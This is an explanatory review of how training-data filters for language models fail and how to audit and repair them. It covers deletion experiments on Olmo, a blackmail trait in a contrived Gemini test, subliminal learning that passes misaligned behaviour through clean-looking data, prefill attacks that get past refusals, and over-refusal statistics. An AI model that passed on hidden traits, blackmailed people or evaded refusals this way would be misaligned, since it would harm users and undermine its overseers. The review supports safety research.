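Retraining the full model dozens of times would have cost too much, so the researchers worked with a cheaper copy. They took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as it stood after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of the instruction data for its reasoning version. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. They then looked at seven behaviours:

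- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing risky requests and redirecting the user

To find the examples responsible for each behaviour, the researchers scored all 25,000 in several ways. A Gemini model read each example and rated it from −5 to 5. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, learned to separate answers that showed the behaviour from answers that didn't. Other methods compared the changes in activations that training had caused, or estimated each example's influence from gradients. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% under each method, retrained the model and asked it 100 questions per behaviour.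 As a control, they deleted the same number of examples at random.

For six of the seven behaviours, targeted deletion generally worked no better than random deletion. In the most striking case, deleting 2,500 selected examples didn't make the model validate feelings any less, even though only about 50 examples, or 0.2%, combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern". One probe did seem to remove the ethical frameworks, but that model also scored like the midtrained one on every other behaviour, so its training had probably gone badly.

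Training on coding problems alone still gave the model a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides, which few people would look for in coding answers. It also led to less bold text and less validation of feelings, but did not increase refusals.

Refusal was also the one behaviour that deletion clearly reduced. When the researchers added the top-scoring refusal examples to the coding data, refusals came back. Deletion probably worked because refusals are concentrated in a small part of the data. Olmo's three safety datasets make up about 4% of the full mix, so deleting a well-chosen 10% can remove nearly all of them. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because examples that validate feelings are even rarer.

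The selection methods themselves worked in a simpler test. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then used each method in turn to choose half of the mixture to delete.

| Method of choosing 6,000 examples | Financial examples deleted | Misaligned answers afterwards |
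|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Gradient-based influence | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Gemini as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The gradient-based method deleted more of the bad examples than the activation method did but reduced misalignment much less. So the effect of a filter can depend more on which bad examples it catches than on how many, and recall measures only the share it catches.

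This test was much easier than the main one because all the bad data came from one source and the researchers deleted half of the mixture instead of a tenth or a quarter. In the main experiment, the judge's instructions may also have made bold text harder to find, since the researchers told Gemini to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference to the user.

### Chatbot text in midtraining

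The model may have learned these behaviours before the researchers deleted anything. Olmo's midtraining data already contains many worked examples of reasoning, as well as the Tulu 3 instruction dataset, from which Olmo's developers built much of the later instruction data. If midtraining teaches the model what a chatbot sounds like, almost any chat data afterwards may be enough to make it respond like one.

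Rosser and Lee favour this explanation and found some support for it. When they started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay,", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. This closed the whole gap for some behaviours, but it didn't increase refusals at all. A reasonable gap also remained for bold text and validation of feelings.

The researchers then restarted from the model as it was before midtraining. It needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant, and it ended up with mostly the same behaviours. They repeated the deletions for two of these behaviours: presenting both sides and validating feelings. Targeted deletion now worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at the 10% level, but they still found the effect surprisingly small. Models that showed less of a behaviour also tended to be worse assistants in general, so even these reductions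 are hard to interpret.

Midtraining therefore seems to explain part of the result. The rest could come from pretraining, since the web contains many chatbot conversations, or from weak traces of the behaviour spread across the instruction data.

The study has other limits. The cheap copy gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. The result for bold text is also disputed. Rosser and Lee report that stripping the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce bold in the answers. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help found that it did when the right part of the data was changed. The reader also measured far more bold in the midtrained model (69% against 29%), but warned that the replication could be wrong too. In the same discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining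 data.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

A second team found the same pattern in a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examined unwanted traits including date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The researchers fine-tuned the Gemini base model on 10,000 requests from Olmo's instruction data. The model developed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely didn't with Olmo's original answers. The requests were identical, so the difference must come from the answers.

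The researchers then searched for the requests that affected each behaviour. For 734 of the 10,000 requests, one of the answers mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's for only those requests, date confusion disappeared. When they deleted those requests instead, it stayed almost unchanged. The same happened with blackmail and the 540 requests where an answer involved role-play.

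So the right examples had been found, but deleting them did not remove the behaviour. Deletion leaves the model with no instruction about dates, and it seems to fill the gap from the rest of Gemini's answers or from what it learned earlier, whereas replacement gives it something else to imitate. Google DeepMind couldn't tell whether the remaining answers contained mild versions of the behaviour or conveyed a general character that includes it.

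### Signals in text that looks clean

Text can also pass on a trait without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format. A student model trained on the remaining lists named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before.

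A teacher model can pass on harmful behaviour through numbers, as well as a love of owls. The version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026 includes a misaligned teacher. According to Nature Asia, its students wrote harmful answers even though the researchers had also filtered out numbers with negative associations.

A teacher model told to love owls gives slightly different probabilities to everything it might write, including numbers. A student model trained on those numbers learns to match those probabilities. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, the adjustments that make it match the numbers also tend to make it more like the teacher in other respects. This is why Cloud and colleagues held that the two must share a base model.

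Part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that kept only the teacher's frequencies. These lists retained between 40% and 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in larger Olmo models.

Tang and colleagues also found that a shared base model isn't necessary, though it helps a lot. When a Pythia student and its teacher were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a student could learn to count letters from a teacher's answers to ordinary requests. A student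 with the same base model as its teacher improved, but one with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

The effect is real but varies with the model and the preference being passed on. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a Qwen student that named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A Ministral student hardly changed, and students named some animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured them.

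Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA and disappears when all of a model's weights are trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that whether it disappears depends on the amount of data. With 25,800 lists from a teacher model that had a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA setting named cats 87% of the time, and a student with all its weights trained named them 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the student with all its weights trained also acquired a strong preference for cats.

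An ordinary content filter could not catch this. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from normal ones, and it scored an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. But the lists still contain the information. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given set of lists. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instruction they recovered named the right animal.

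Lists of numbers are artificial, but similar transfer occurs with ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model with a particular preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. Rules and a model-based judge removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country. Although the judge was told what to look for, the preference still reached students, including students from other model families. Later work found that the remaining answers contain faint traces of the preference that people and language models can often identify. A better filter might therefore have helped here, though it wouldn't with numbers.

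*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same thing with social prejudice. A biased teacher model wrote stories, code and maths solutions. A keyword filter removed everything that named the group in question, and a language model then removed indirect references. After training on the stories that passed both filters, student models from three families chose stereotyped answers more often on questions where the correct answer was "unknown". Their average bias scores rose by 16 to 25 points. These figures are somewhat high because they were taken at the point in training when each bias peaked.

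Code had a smaller effect, with an average rise of 7.9 points, and maths had almost none, perhaps because a worked solution leaves little freedom in how to write it. The effect was also weaker when the teacher came from another model family. The Mistral student's average rise fell from about 19 points to 7, and the Olmo student became slightly less biased. Cho and colleagues' statistical test on whole datasets flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but it requires knowing which bias to look for.

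When developers train a model on the outputs of another company's model, the two rarely share a base, so the main danger is probably faint traces in the wording. Developers who train a new model on answers from an earlier version of their own may face both this danger and the one that depends on a shared base.

### Working out what the filter removed

A model can also combine permitted facts to infer information its developers tried to withhold. This is hard to study with real text because nobody can be sure what a filter missed. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces MedSafetyWorld, a small invented world in which drugs have fixed effects and the researchers control every sentence.

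A statement in this world can go from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure") or from an effect to a drug ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"), and the effect can be safe or unsafe. Only statements that go from an unsafe effect to a drug count as harmful, because they tell someone how to hurt a person. "Drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless, since a patient may need to know it.

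The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on different versions of the text. One version left out all the harmful statements but kept the other three kinds. After safety training, every model refused direct requests for harmful information. The researchers got past the filtered model's refusals 30.60% of the time by writing the start of its answer. When they instead trained it further on harmless data, it gave harmful answers 43.20% of the time.

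The filtered model's training data did not include the statement that heart failure can be caused by drug B. But it did include the statement that drug B leads to heart failure, along with many safe facts stated in both directions. The model could therefore learn to reverse facts and apply this to the unsafe ones. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them worked even less well, with rates of 43.00% and 62.00%.

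Removing every mention of an unsafe effect brought both rates close to zero, but it also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. This world contains only drugs and their effects, so a filter that broad removes much of what a model could learn about it. If any of the safe questions were about side effects, part of the drop was unavoidable, because the answers were missing from the training data.

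Filtering can do much less harm to general performance when the training data comes from the web, where a dangerous subject makes up a tiny part of the text. *Deep Ignorance* removed most text on the subject it targeted, with almost no loss on general tests. Its filter may have worked because it was more like the broad filter in MedSafetyWorld than the narrow one.

Li and colleagues' best method kept the harmless statements and inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", at regular intervals in the text. The two attacks then succeeded 7.60% and 2.20% of the time, and accuracy was 75.00%. The model could presumably still work out the harmful facts, but it had learned to stop when it began to state them. MedSafetyWorld is tiny and its facts are easy to reverse, so these percentages don't carry over to real models. The results still show that a perfectly accurate filter can fail if it removes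 conclusions and leaves the premises.

### Near-copies of a deleted passage

Much of the web is copied, often with small changes, so a filter that deletes a passage may leave its near-copies behind. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for memorised text.

Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted these passages from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

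When researchers deleted only exact copies of a set of 50-token passages from the training data, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. A stricter filter deleted any text that shared a run of *n* tokens with one of the passages. Even with *n* = 5, the models still completed about 1% of them.

If a copy of a 50-token passage differs by one token, an exact-match filter misses it. The copy still shares a run of at least 25 tokens with the original, so a filter that looks for shared runs of *n* = 20 tokens catches it. If two tokens differ and split the passage evenly, the shared runs are only 16 tokens long, and both filters miss the copy. A model trained on several such copies, each with different changes, can piece together the original wording.

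Liu and colleagues searched the data for a few randomly chosen passages the new models could still complete, and found near-copies of every one. With the strictest filter, more of the surviving passages were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having memorised anything. They found no case of a model creatively reinventing a deleted text.

Near-copies weaken classifiers as well. Suppose that a passage exists in 20 versions and that a classifier catches each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one version survives is

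1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

even though the filter's recall is excellent. Real versions resemble each other, so a classifier will more often catch all of them or miss all of them, but recall per document still overstates how much information has gone.

### From deletions to the finished model

Deleting the right examples doesn't prove that the model has changed. NVIDIA's filter for political phrases, for instance, could delete only slanted text and still leave a slanted model. An ablation can show whether a filter had an effect, but it needs a control in which researchers delete the same amount of data at random. Without that control, Rosser and Lee could have mistaken the general damage from losing a quarter of the data for evidence that the filter worked.

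By the same reasoning, a biased deletion doesn't prove that the model is biased. Training Olmo only on coding problems excludes every conversation about feelings, yet the model still learned to validate feelings to some extent. A trait can also be present in the data without reaching the model. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's favourite animal even from lists that had no effect on the student. C4's word list removed text in some dialects far more often than in others, which is a reason to test models on those dialects but not yet evidence that the models handle them worse as a result.

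Biased deletions are more likely to matter when little else in the data could make up for them, as with facts about a rare disease, the grammar of a small language, or refusals in instruction data.

Even the results of a retraining experiment hold only for the kind of training it used. Feng and colleagues found that the same lists of numbers had almost no effect under one training setup and a very strong effect under another. Rosser and Lee used LoRA and 1% of the data, so a filter that had no effect in their experiment could still have one in a full training run, or vice versa.

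## Auditing a filter and repairing its effects

Developers can find many of a filter's mistakes before they train a full model. A sensible order for the work is:

1. Record which rule removed, reweighted or relabelled each item.
2. For every rule, have people label random samples of the items it removed and the items it kept.
3. Use the labels to estimate precision and recall, with confidence intervals.
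4. Compare removal rates across dialects, topics and identity groups.
5. Train matched models with and without the filter.
6. Test those models both for compliance with harmful requests and for false refusals.

The first four steps require storage and labelling but little computing. Training matched models takes a lot of computing, so researchers have also looked for less demanding ways to trace a model's behaviour back to its data.

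### Recording each decision

A useful record of a removal includes the item, the rule and its version, and any score and threshold. In most pipelines the rules run one after another, so removals are attributed to early rules even when later rules would have removed the same documents. Running every rule separately on a sample of the raw data avoids this.

*No Second Run* (2026) describes three odd patterns that a language model's developers noticed in its output during pilot runs. AI agents searched the training data for matching text, traced it back through six data pipelines and inspected the intermediate data from more than 30 processing stages. One pattern came from a stage that had cleaned its text badly, another from a stage that had let through synthetic examples that all followed a fixed template, and the third from a data-generation prompt that had produced too little variety. Without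 the intermediate data, the developers could still have found the bad examples, but they would have had to guess which stage to fix.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, kept similar records for preference labels. A Llama model noted the topic of each prompt and answered nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted actionable steps and whether the response was a refusal. Eight written rules then turned these notes into a verdict. For example, a refusal counts as justified if the user requested a method on a sensitive topic. A fixed ranking of the verdicts determined which of two responses the new model should prefer.

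Anyone with the stored notes can recompute every label without running the Llama model again, but the labels can still be wrong. If the model misclassifies a chemistry student's question as a request for instructions, the rules will reproduce that error every time.

Records of excluded items are just as useful. When Lyu and Rahmani checked the Llama model on 200 prompts that people had annotated, its output was unusable for eight. That is only 4%, but all eight were harmful prompts about self-harm. A pipeline that drops such failures without recording them would lose examples on a subject where they are most needed.

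### How much a sample can show

Confidence intervals show whether a sample is large enough for the decision at hand. When Minder and colleagues audited the SafeLM classifier, only 2.7% of 975 documents with the top harm score deserved it. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.027 × 0.973 / 975) ≈ 0.0052

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, or ±1.0 percentage point. The precision is therefore probably between 1.7% and 3.7%. (Wilson's method, which suits small percentages better, gives 1.9% to 3.9%.) It is very low anywhere in that range, so labelling more documents would not change what a developer should do.

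The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the annotator is too lenient, a larger sample will not correct that, so a second annotator should label some of the same items. The calculation also assumes that the documents are independent. If 200 of the 975 were near-identical pages from one spam site, the real uncertainty would be larger, and it would be better to sample sites first and then pages within them.

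Kept items are harder to audit, because harmful ones are rare among them. Suppose that people read 1,000 random kept documents and find nothing harmful. The highest harm rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the *p* that solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 0.3%. In a corpus of 500 million documents, roughly the size of the one that Minder and colleagues used, that allows for 1.5 million harmful documents.

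A clean sample of 1,000 can therefore leave recall almost unknown. Suppose a filter deletes 5 million of the 500 million documents with a precision of 2.7%. It has caught 135,000 harmful documents and may have missed between zero and about 1.5 million, so its recall is between 8% and 100%. Lowering the upper limit on harmful documents to 0.01% of the corpus would take a sample of 30,000 labelled documents with no harmful ones. Even then, the filter could have missed 50,000, and its recall could be as low as 73%.

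It is more efficient to divide the kept documents by score, label more of those just below the threshold, and weight each group by its size. This finds harmful documents that narrowly passed the filter, but does little to find those to which the classifier gave very low scores.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains how the company filtered the data for an image generator, and describes a way to search for images that a filter misses. OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of its classifier on different parts of the labelled data to find violent or sexual images that the classifier tended to miss. OpenAI then looked for similar images in the unlabelled data and had people label them. This method improves a filter, but the images it finds are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate recall.

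### Comparing groups

Auditors should calculate a group's removal rate as the share of all its documents that the filter removes, not as the group's share of the documents that some filter has already flagged. They should also compare groups within the same topic and type of text, since a gap between two dialects may really be a gap between song lyrics and news. Where developers repeat high-scoring pages, the number of copies also matters.

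Auditors should sample small groups separately, because a random 1,000 documents would contain only about one in a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the corpus. Even with 200 documents from the dialect and a removal rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 percentage points. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the usual 95% level should also expect one false alarm, and so should check any surprising gap on fresh data. People who know the dialect should read some of the documents, because automatic dialect labels can be badly wrong.

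### Matched models and loss masking

Deleting documents before training changes more than the content the model sees. Later documents move forward, so the model sees them in different batches, and the run must either end earlier or use replacement text. Any of these changes could cause a difference between the filtered and unfiltered models.

To avoid the problem, Minder and colleagues left the flagged documents in place and excluded them from the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The loss over a text is

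loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position *t* and p is the probability that the model gave it. For an ordinary token mₜ is 1. In a flagged document mₜ is 0, so the model still processes the words but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. The unfiltered model and the filtered one therefore received exactly the same batches.

The researchers also used loss masking to compare early and late training on the first-person reflections. In the late version, they repeated the annotated documents during midtraining but computed the loss only on the reflections. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens, and only the timing differed.

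Masking has drawbacks as a control. The filtered model learned from 27.6 billion fewer tokens out of 500 billion. Training a third model with a random 5.5% of tokens masked would show whether the difference in token count mattered. The masked text may also influence the model as context for other text.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that a model can still learn from text whose loss is masked. The experiment removed medical words from training, either by masking their loss or by replacing them with a placeholder. At 1.8 billion parameters, the masked model later needed only about a quarter as much medical fine-tuning as the placeholder model to catch up with an unfiltered one. Masking whole documents would probably leak less, because here the masked words appeared within sentences the model was still learning from. Still, a control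 that uses masking may understate the effect of deleting the text.

Comparisons of matched models need to test for both refusing harmless prompts and failing to refuse toxic ones. In Lyu and Rahmani's experiment, preference training reduced refusals of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound unsafe from 45.19% to 40.82%. It also reduced refusals of 655 toxic prompts, from 86.11% to 84.98%. Testing only the harmless prompts would have missed this small loss. The figures after training are averages over five runs with different random seeds, which is sensible when the differences are this small.

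The counting method also matters, because harm rates per answer and per prompt are both legitimate but not comparable. In most of their jailbreak tests, Minder and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful. A model that gives a harmful answer 20% of the time would fail such a test on 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of prompts, assuming independent answers.

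### Tracing a behaviour to its data

If a trained model misbehaves, developers can try to find the training examples responsible without retraining the model once for each suspect example. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2. After preference training, the model complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if they came with an instruction about form. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor unless the user asked for no more than 50 words.

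The researchers took 150 such prompts and subtracted the model's internal activations for the old answer from those for the new one. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the unwanted change. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely these differences aligned with the direction of the unwanted change.

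Deleting the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs, so that the model learned to favour the originally rejected answer, reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered performance in school maths. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the original labels may have been wrong. Twenty language models had written the answers in the pairs, and leaving out the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

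Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for using a language model as a judge. The more expensive methods did better when the researchers deleted only a few pairs. The $30 doesn't include building the probe or retraining the model. Retraining makes this evidence convincing because it shows that the selected pairs affected the behaviour.

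A ranking alone is much weaker evidence. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that every behaviour has some example that ranks highest, and usually others that teach the opposite. The ranking doesn't explain why the model learned one behaviour rather than the other.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn before training it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared how often groups of features appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data and measured how its answers changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the changes for concepts across the whole dataset. They explained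 58% for concepts tied to a particular kind of prompt, perhaps because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. They measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so predictions for unfamiliar requests could be worse.

The method showed that Dolci taught Olmo to comply with harmful requests. It also revealed effects nobody would have thought to test for. For example, preference training made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish (Ai2, 2026).

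Bhalla and colleagues used a regex to delete the preference pairs that trained the model to write questionable fan fiction, but training still made such stories somewhat more common. As in the Olmo filtering study by Rosser and Lee, the behaviour had an earlier source, in this case the instruction data from the previous stage, which contained a much larger group of these stories.

To restore refusals of harmful requests, the researchers compared deleting pairs with changing the reward to

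r′ = r − λs

where *r* is the original reward, *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing false refusals. Deleting pairs can only stop the data from teaching something, whereas a large enough penalty can teach the opposite. The method requires a reliable measure of *s*, however, and it did little about general flattery, for which the data contained few clear examples.

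Predictions from data alone can also pick up something simpler than intended. Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted how preference training would change the values Olmo 3 expresses in its answers. They averaged the activation differences between preferred and rejected answers and compared the result with a direction for each value. The predicted order of the changes correlated at 0.741 with the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match.

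But most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often. *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of this work, explains that for some of the 265 values it tests, the answer that best expresses the value is usually a refusal. For example, a model shows respect for intellectual property by declining to copy a protected work. If the model refuses less, its scores for all such values fall together, so a method that detects only the drop in refusals can seem to predict dozens of separate changes.

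The researchers rebuilt the test without refusals, and the changes still correlated somewhat with how safety-related a value was. They call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive". The method takes little compute, and using 1% of the dataset gave similar predictions. It may therefore work as an early warning that a dataset will make a model less cautious, but it does not yet reliably predict changes in particular values.

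In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) aimed to explain how single examples affect refusals. They fitted a simple formula that predicts refusals from 75 internal features of a small Llama model, then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change it. Two researchers checked the descriptions of 25 features and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.648, described in the paper as substantial). The formula is weaker, since it was right on 67.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. That is encouraging, but 200 examples are far fewer than developers use.

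### Repairing a filter

Developers have several options if an audit finds that a filter does damage. The table compares their costs and the evidence for them.

| Repair | Main extra cost | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck flagged items with a better classifier | Under 1% of training computation in one case | Dangerous knowledge and general ability |
| Tag items and keep them | Adding tags and training the model to use them | Extraction of harmful facts and accuracy on safe ones, in a tiny invented world |
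| Remove single tokens | Running a classifier on every token | Medical knowledge, nearby knowledge, refusals and resistance to retraining |
| Reweight what remains | Scoring every kept item | Word frequencies in captions, and an informal comparison of generated images |

The easiest repair is usually to add a second classifier, if the first filter passes on the documents it flags instead of deleting them. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding one kept many of the documents that the blocklist had flagged, and the filtering reduced dangerous knowledge about as much as the blocklist alone did.

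Tagging training data by source lets developers postpone the decision about what to filter out. In *DebugLM* (2026), a model learns during training which dataset each example came from. A developer who later finds a fault in one dataset can put its tag in front of a prompt. If the prompt relates to that dataset, the model gives a standard refusal, and otherwise it answers normally. To teach this, *DebugLM* trains the model to refuse only when the tag matches the example's true source.

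Tagging avoids retraining, but the material stays in the model. Anyone who controls the prompt can leave out the tag, so it offers little protection for open-weight models. If a dataset contains a few bad examples among many good ones, suppressing the whole dataset will cause false refusals. Tagging therefore works better for correcting faults in a developer's own service than for withholding knowledge that nobody should have.

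### Removing single tokens

Document filters discard harmless text and miss harmful text because the two often share a page. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their document classifier marked 18% of the pages in FineWeb-Edu as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Yet 77% of all pages contained some medical tokens, so removing the marked pages would still leave medical text in many others.

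The researchers therefore trained a classifier to label each token. The right label depends on context ("virus" may refer to biology or to computer security), so the classifier reads the text in both directions. To make its training examples, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder on a larger model and marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated them more weakly. Including the neighbouring tokens allowed the classifier to recognise a phrase such as "insert the catheter" as a whole.

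The largest model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing. The largest model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Models trained with either filter scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss outside medicine and biology. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology.

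The choice of filter also affected refusals. Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained on text with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical tokens needs to learn only to refuse questions containing unfamiliar words. If so, the advantage may not extend to behaviour like rudeness, which is expressed in familiar words.

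Token filtering has to start early, because beginning 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. When some of the labels were flipped at random, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably. Removing more text could compensate for a poor classifier, but this reduced general performance and worked best for models with a lot of training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison in *DETER* with models of up to about a billion parameters and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. They fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Token-filtered models needed 1.26 to 2.16 times as much fine-tuning as document-filtered ones, compared with almost nine times for Rathi and Radford's largest model. The two studies used different model sizes and classifiers,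 so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Token filtering also hurt performance on biology more in this comparison. For the largest model, it raised the prediction error on correct answers to biology questions by 1.01, against 0.44 with document filtering. The protection was also weak in absolute terms, since 230,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to close the gap in predicting such papers. Glarou and Jaggi strengthened it by regularly training the model to do worse on some of the removed documents, which raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million.

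### Reweighting what remains

The best-documented case of reweighting comes from an image model, DALL·E 2. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the model's training data with classifiers that favoured recall over precision. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke none of the company's rules. To check the effect, OpenAI trained two smaller image models with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

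The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But it showed almost only men when asked for "a ceo", while the unfiltered model showed some women, though fewer than men. OpenAI suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexual contexts more often than men and that the classifiers might be biased too. It counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

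By these numbers, the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%, since 0.86 / 0.94 ≈ 0.91. That seems too little to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the data in some contexts than in others, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance. Either way, someone auditing only overall word counts could have dismissed the problem.

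To repair the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its own simplified example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real images, a small classifier estimated whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and the weight was

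w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

so an image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set counted 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would recognise broad categories that the filter had thinned out. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule and give every surviving image the same weight, because all of them had passed.

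After reweighting, the changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to 1% and −1%, though it's unclear which figure belongs to which word because OpenAI lists the words in a different order before and after. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, its images were much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the bias. OpenAI gives no percentages for the generated images, so the evidence that reweighting reduced bias is weaker for the model than for the data.

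Reweighting can restore a group's share of the training data, but it doesn't bring back what the filter removed. C4's word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Giving the remaining African American English documents a weight of 0.938 / 0.58 ≈ 1.6 would restore the original ratio, but none of them would contain a listed word. Large weights also repeat a few texts many times, which makes a model more likely to memorise them.

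For its next image model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for important categories such as graphic sexual content, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more training data and reduced the bias against generating women, though the document doesn't report by how much. When developers can still change the filter and retrain, doing so is better than reweighting because it recovers the lost material.

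### What a dataset's documentation should state

Goodfire could trace Olmo's behaviour to individual examples because Ai2 had published the preferred and rejected answers, the intermediate models and the training recipes. Few commercial developers will publish that much, but most of what an outsider needs to judge a filter fits in a short document. It should state:

- the rules, word lists, classifier versions and thresholds, in the order in which they ran
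- how many documents and tokens each rule removed, both in sequence and on its own
- whether the developers deleted, masked, replaced, tagged or reweighted the flagged items, and with what weights or number of copies
- the precision of each rule and an upper limit on what it missed, with sample sizes, intervals and a description of who labelled the samples
- removal rates for dialects, topics and identity groups, and how accurately the developers could identify those groups
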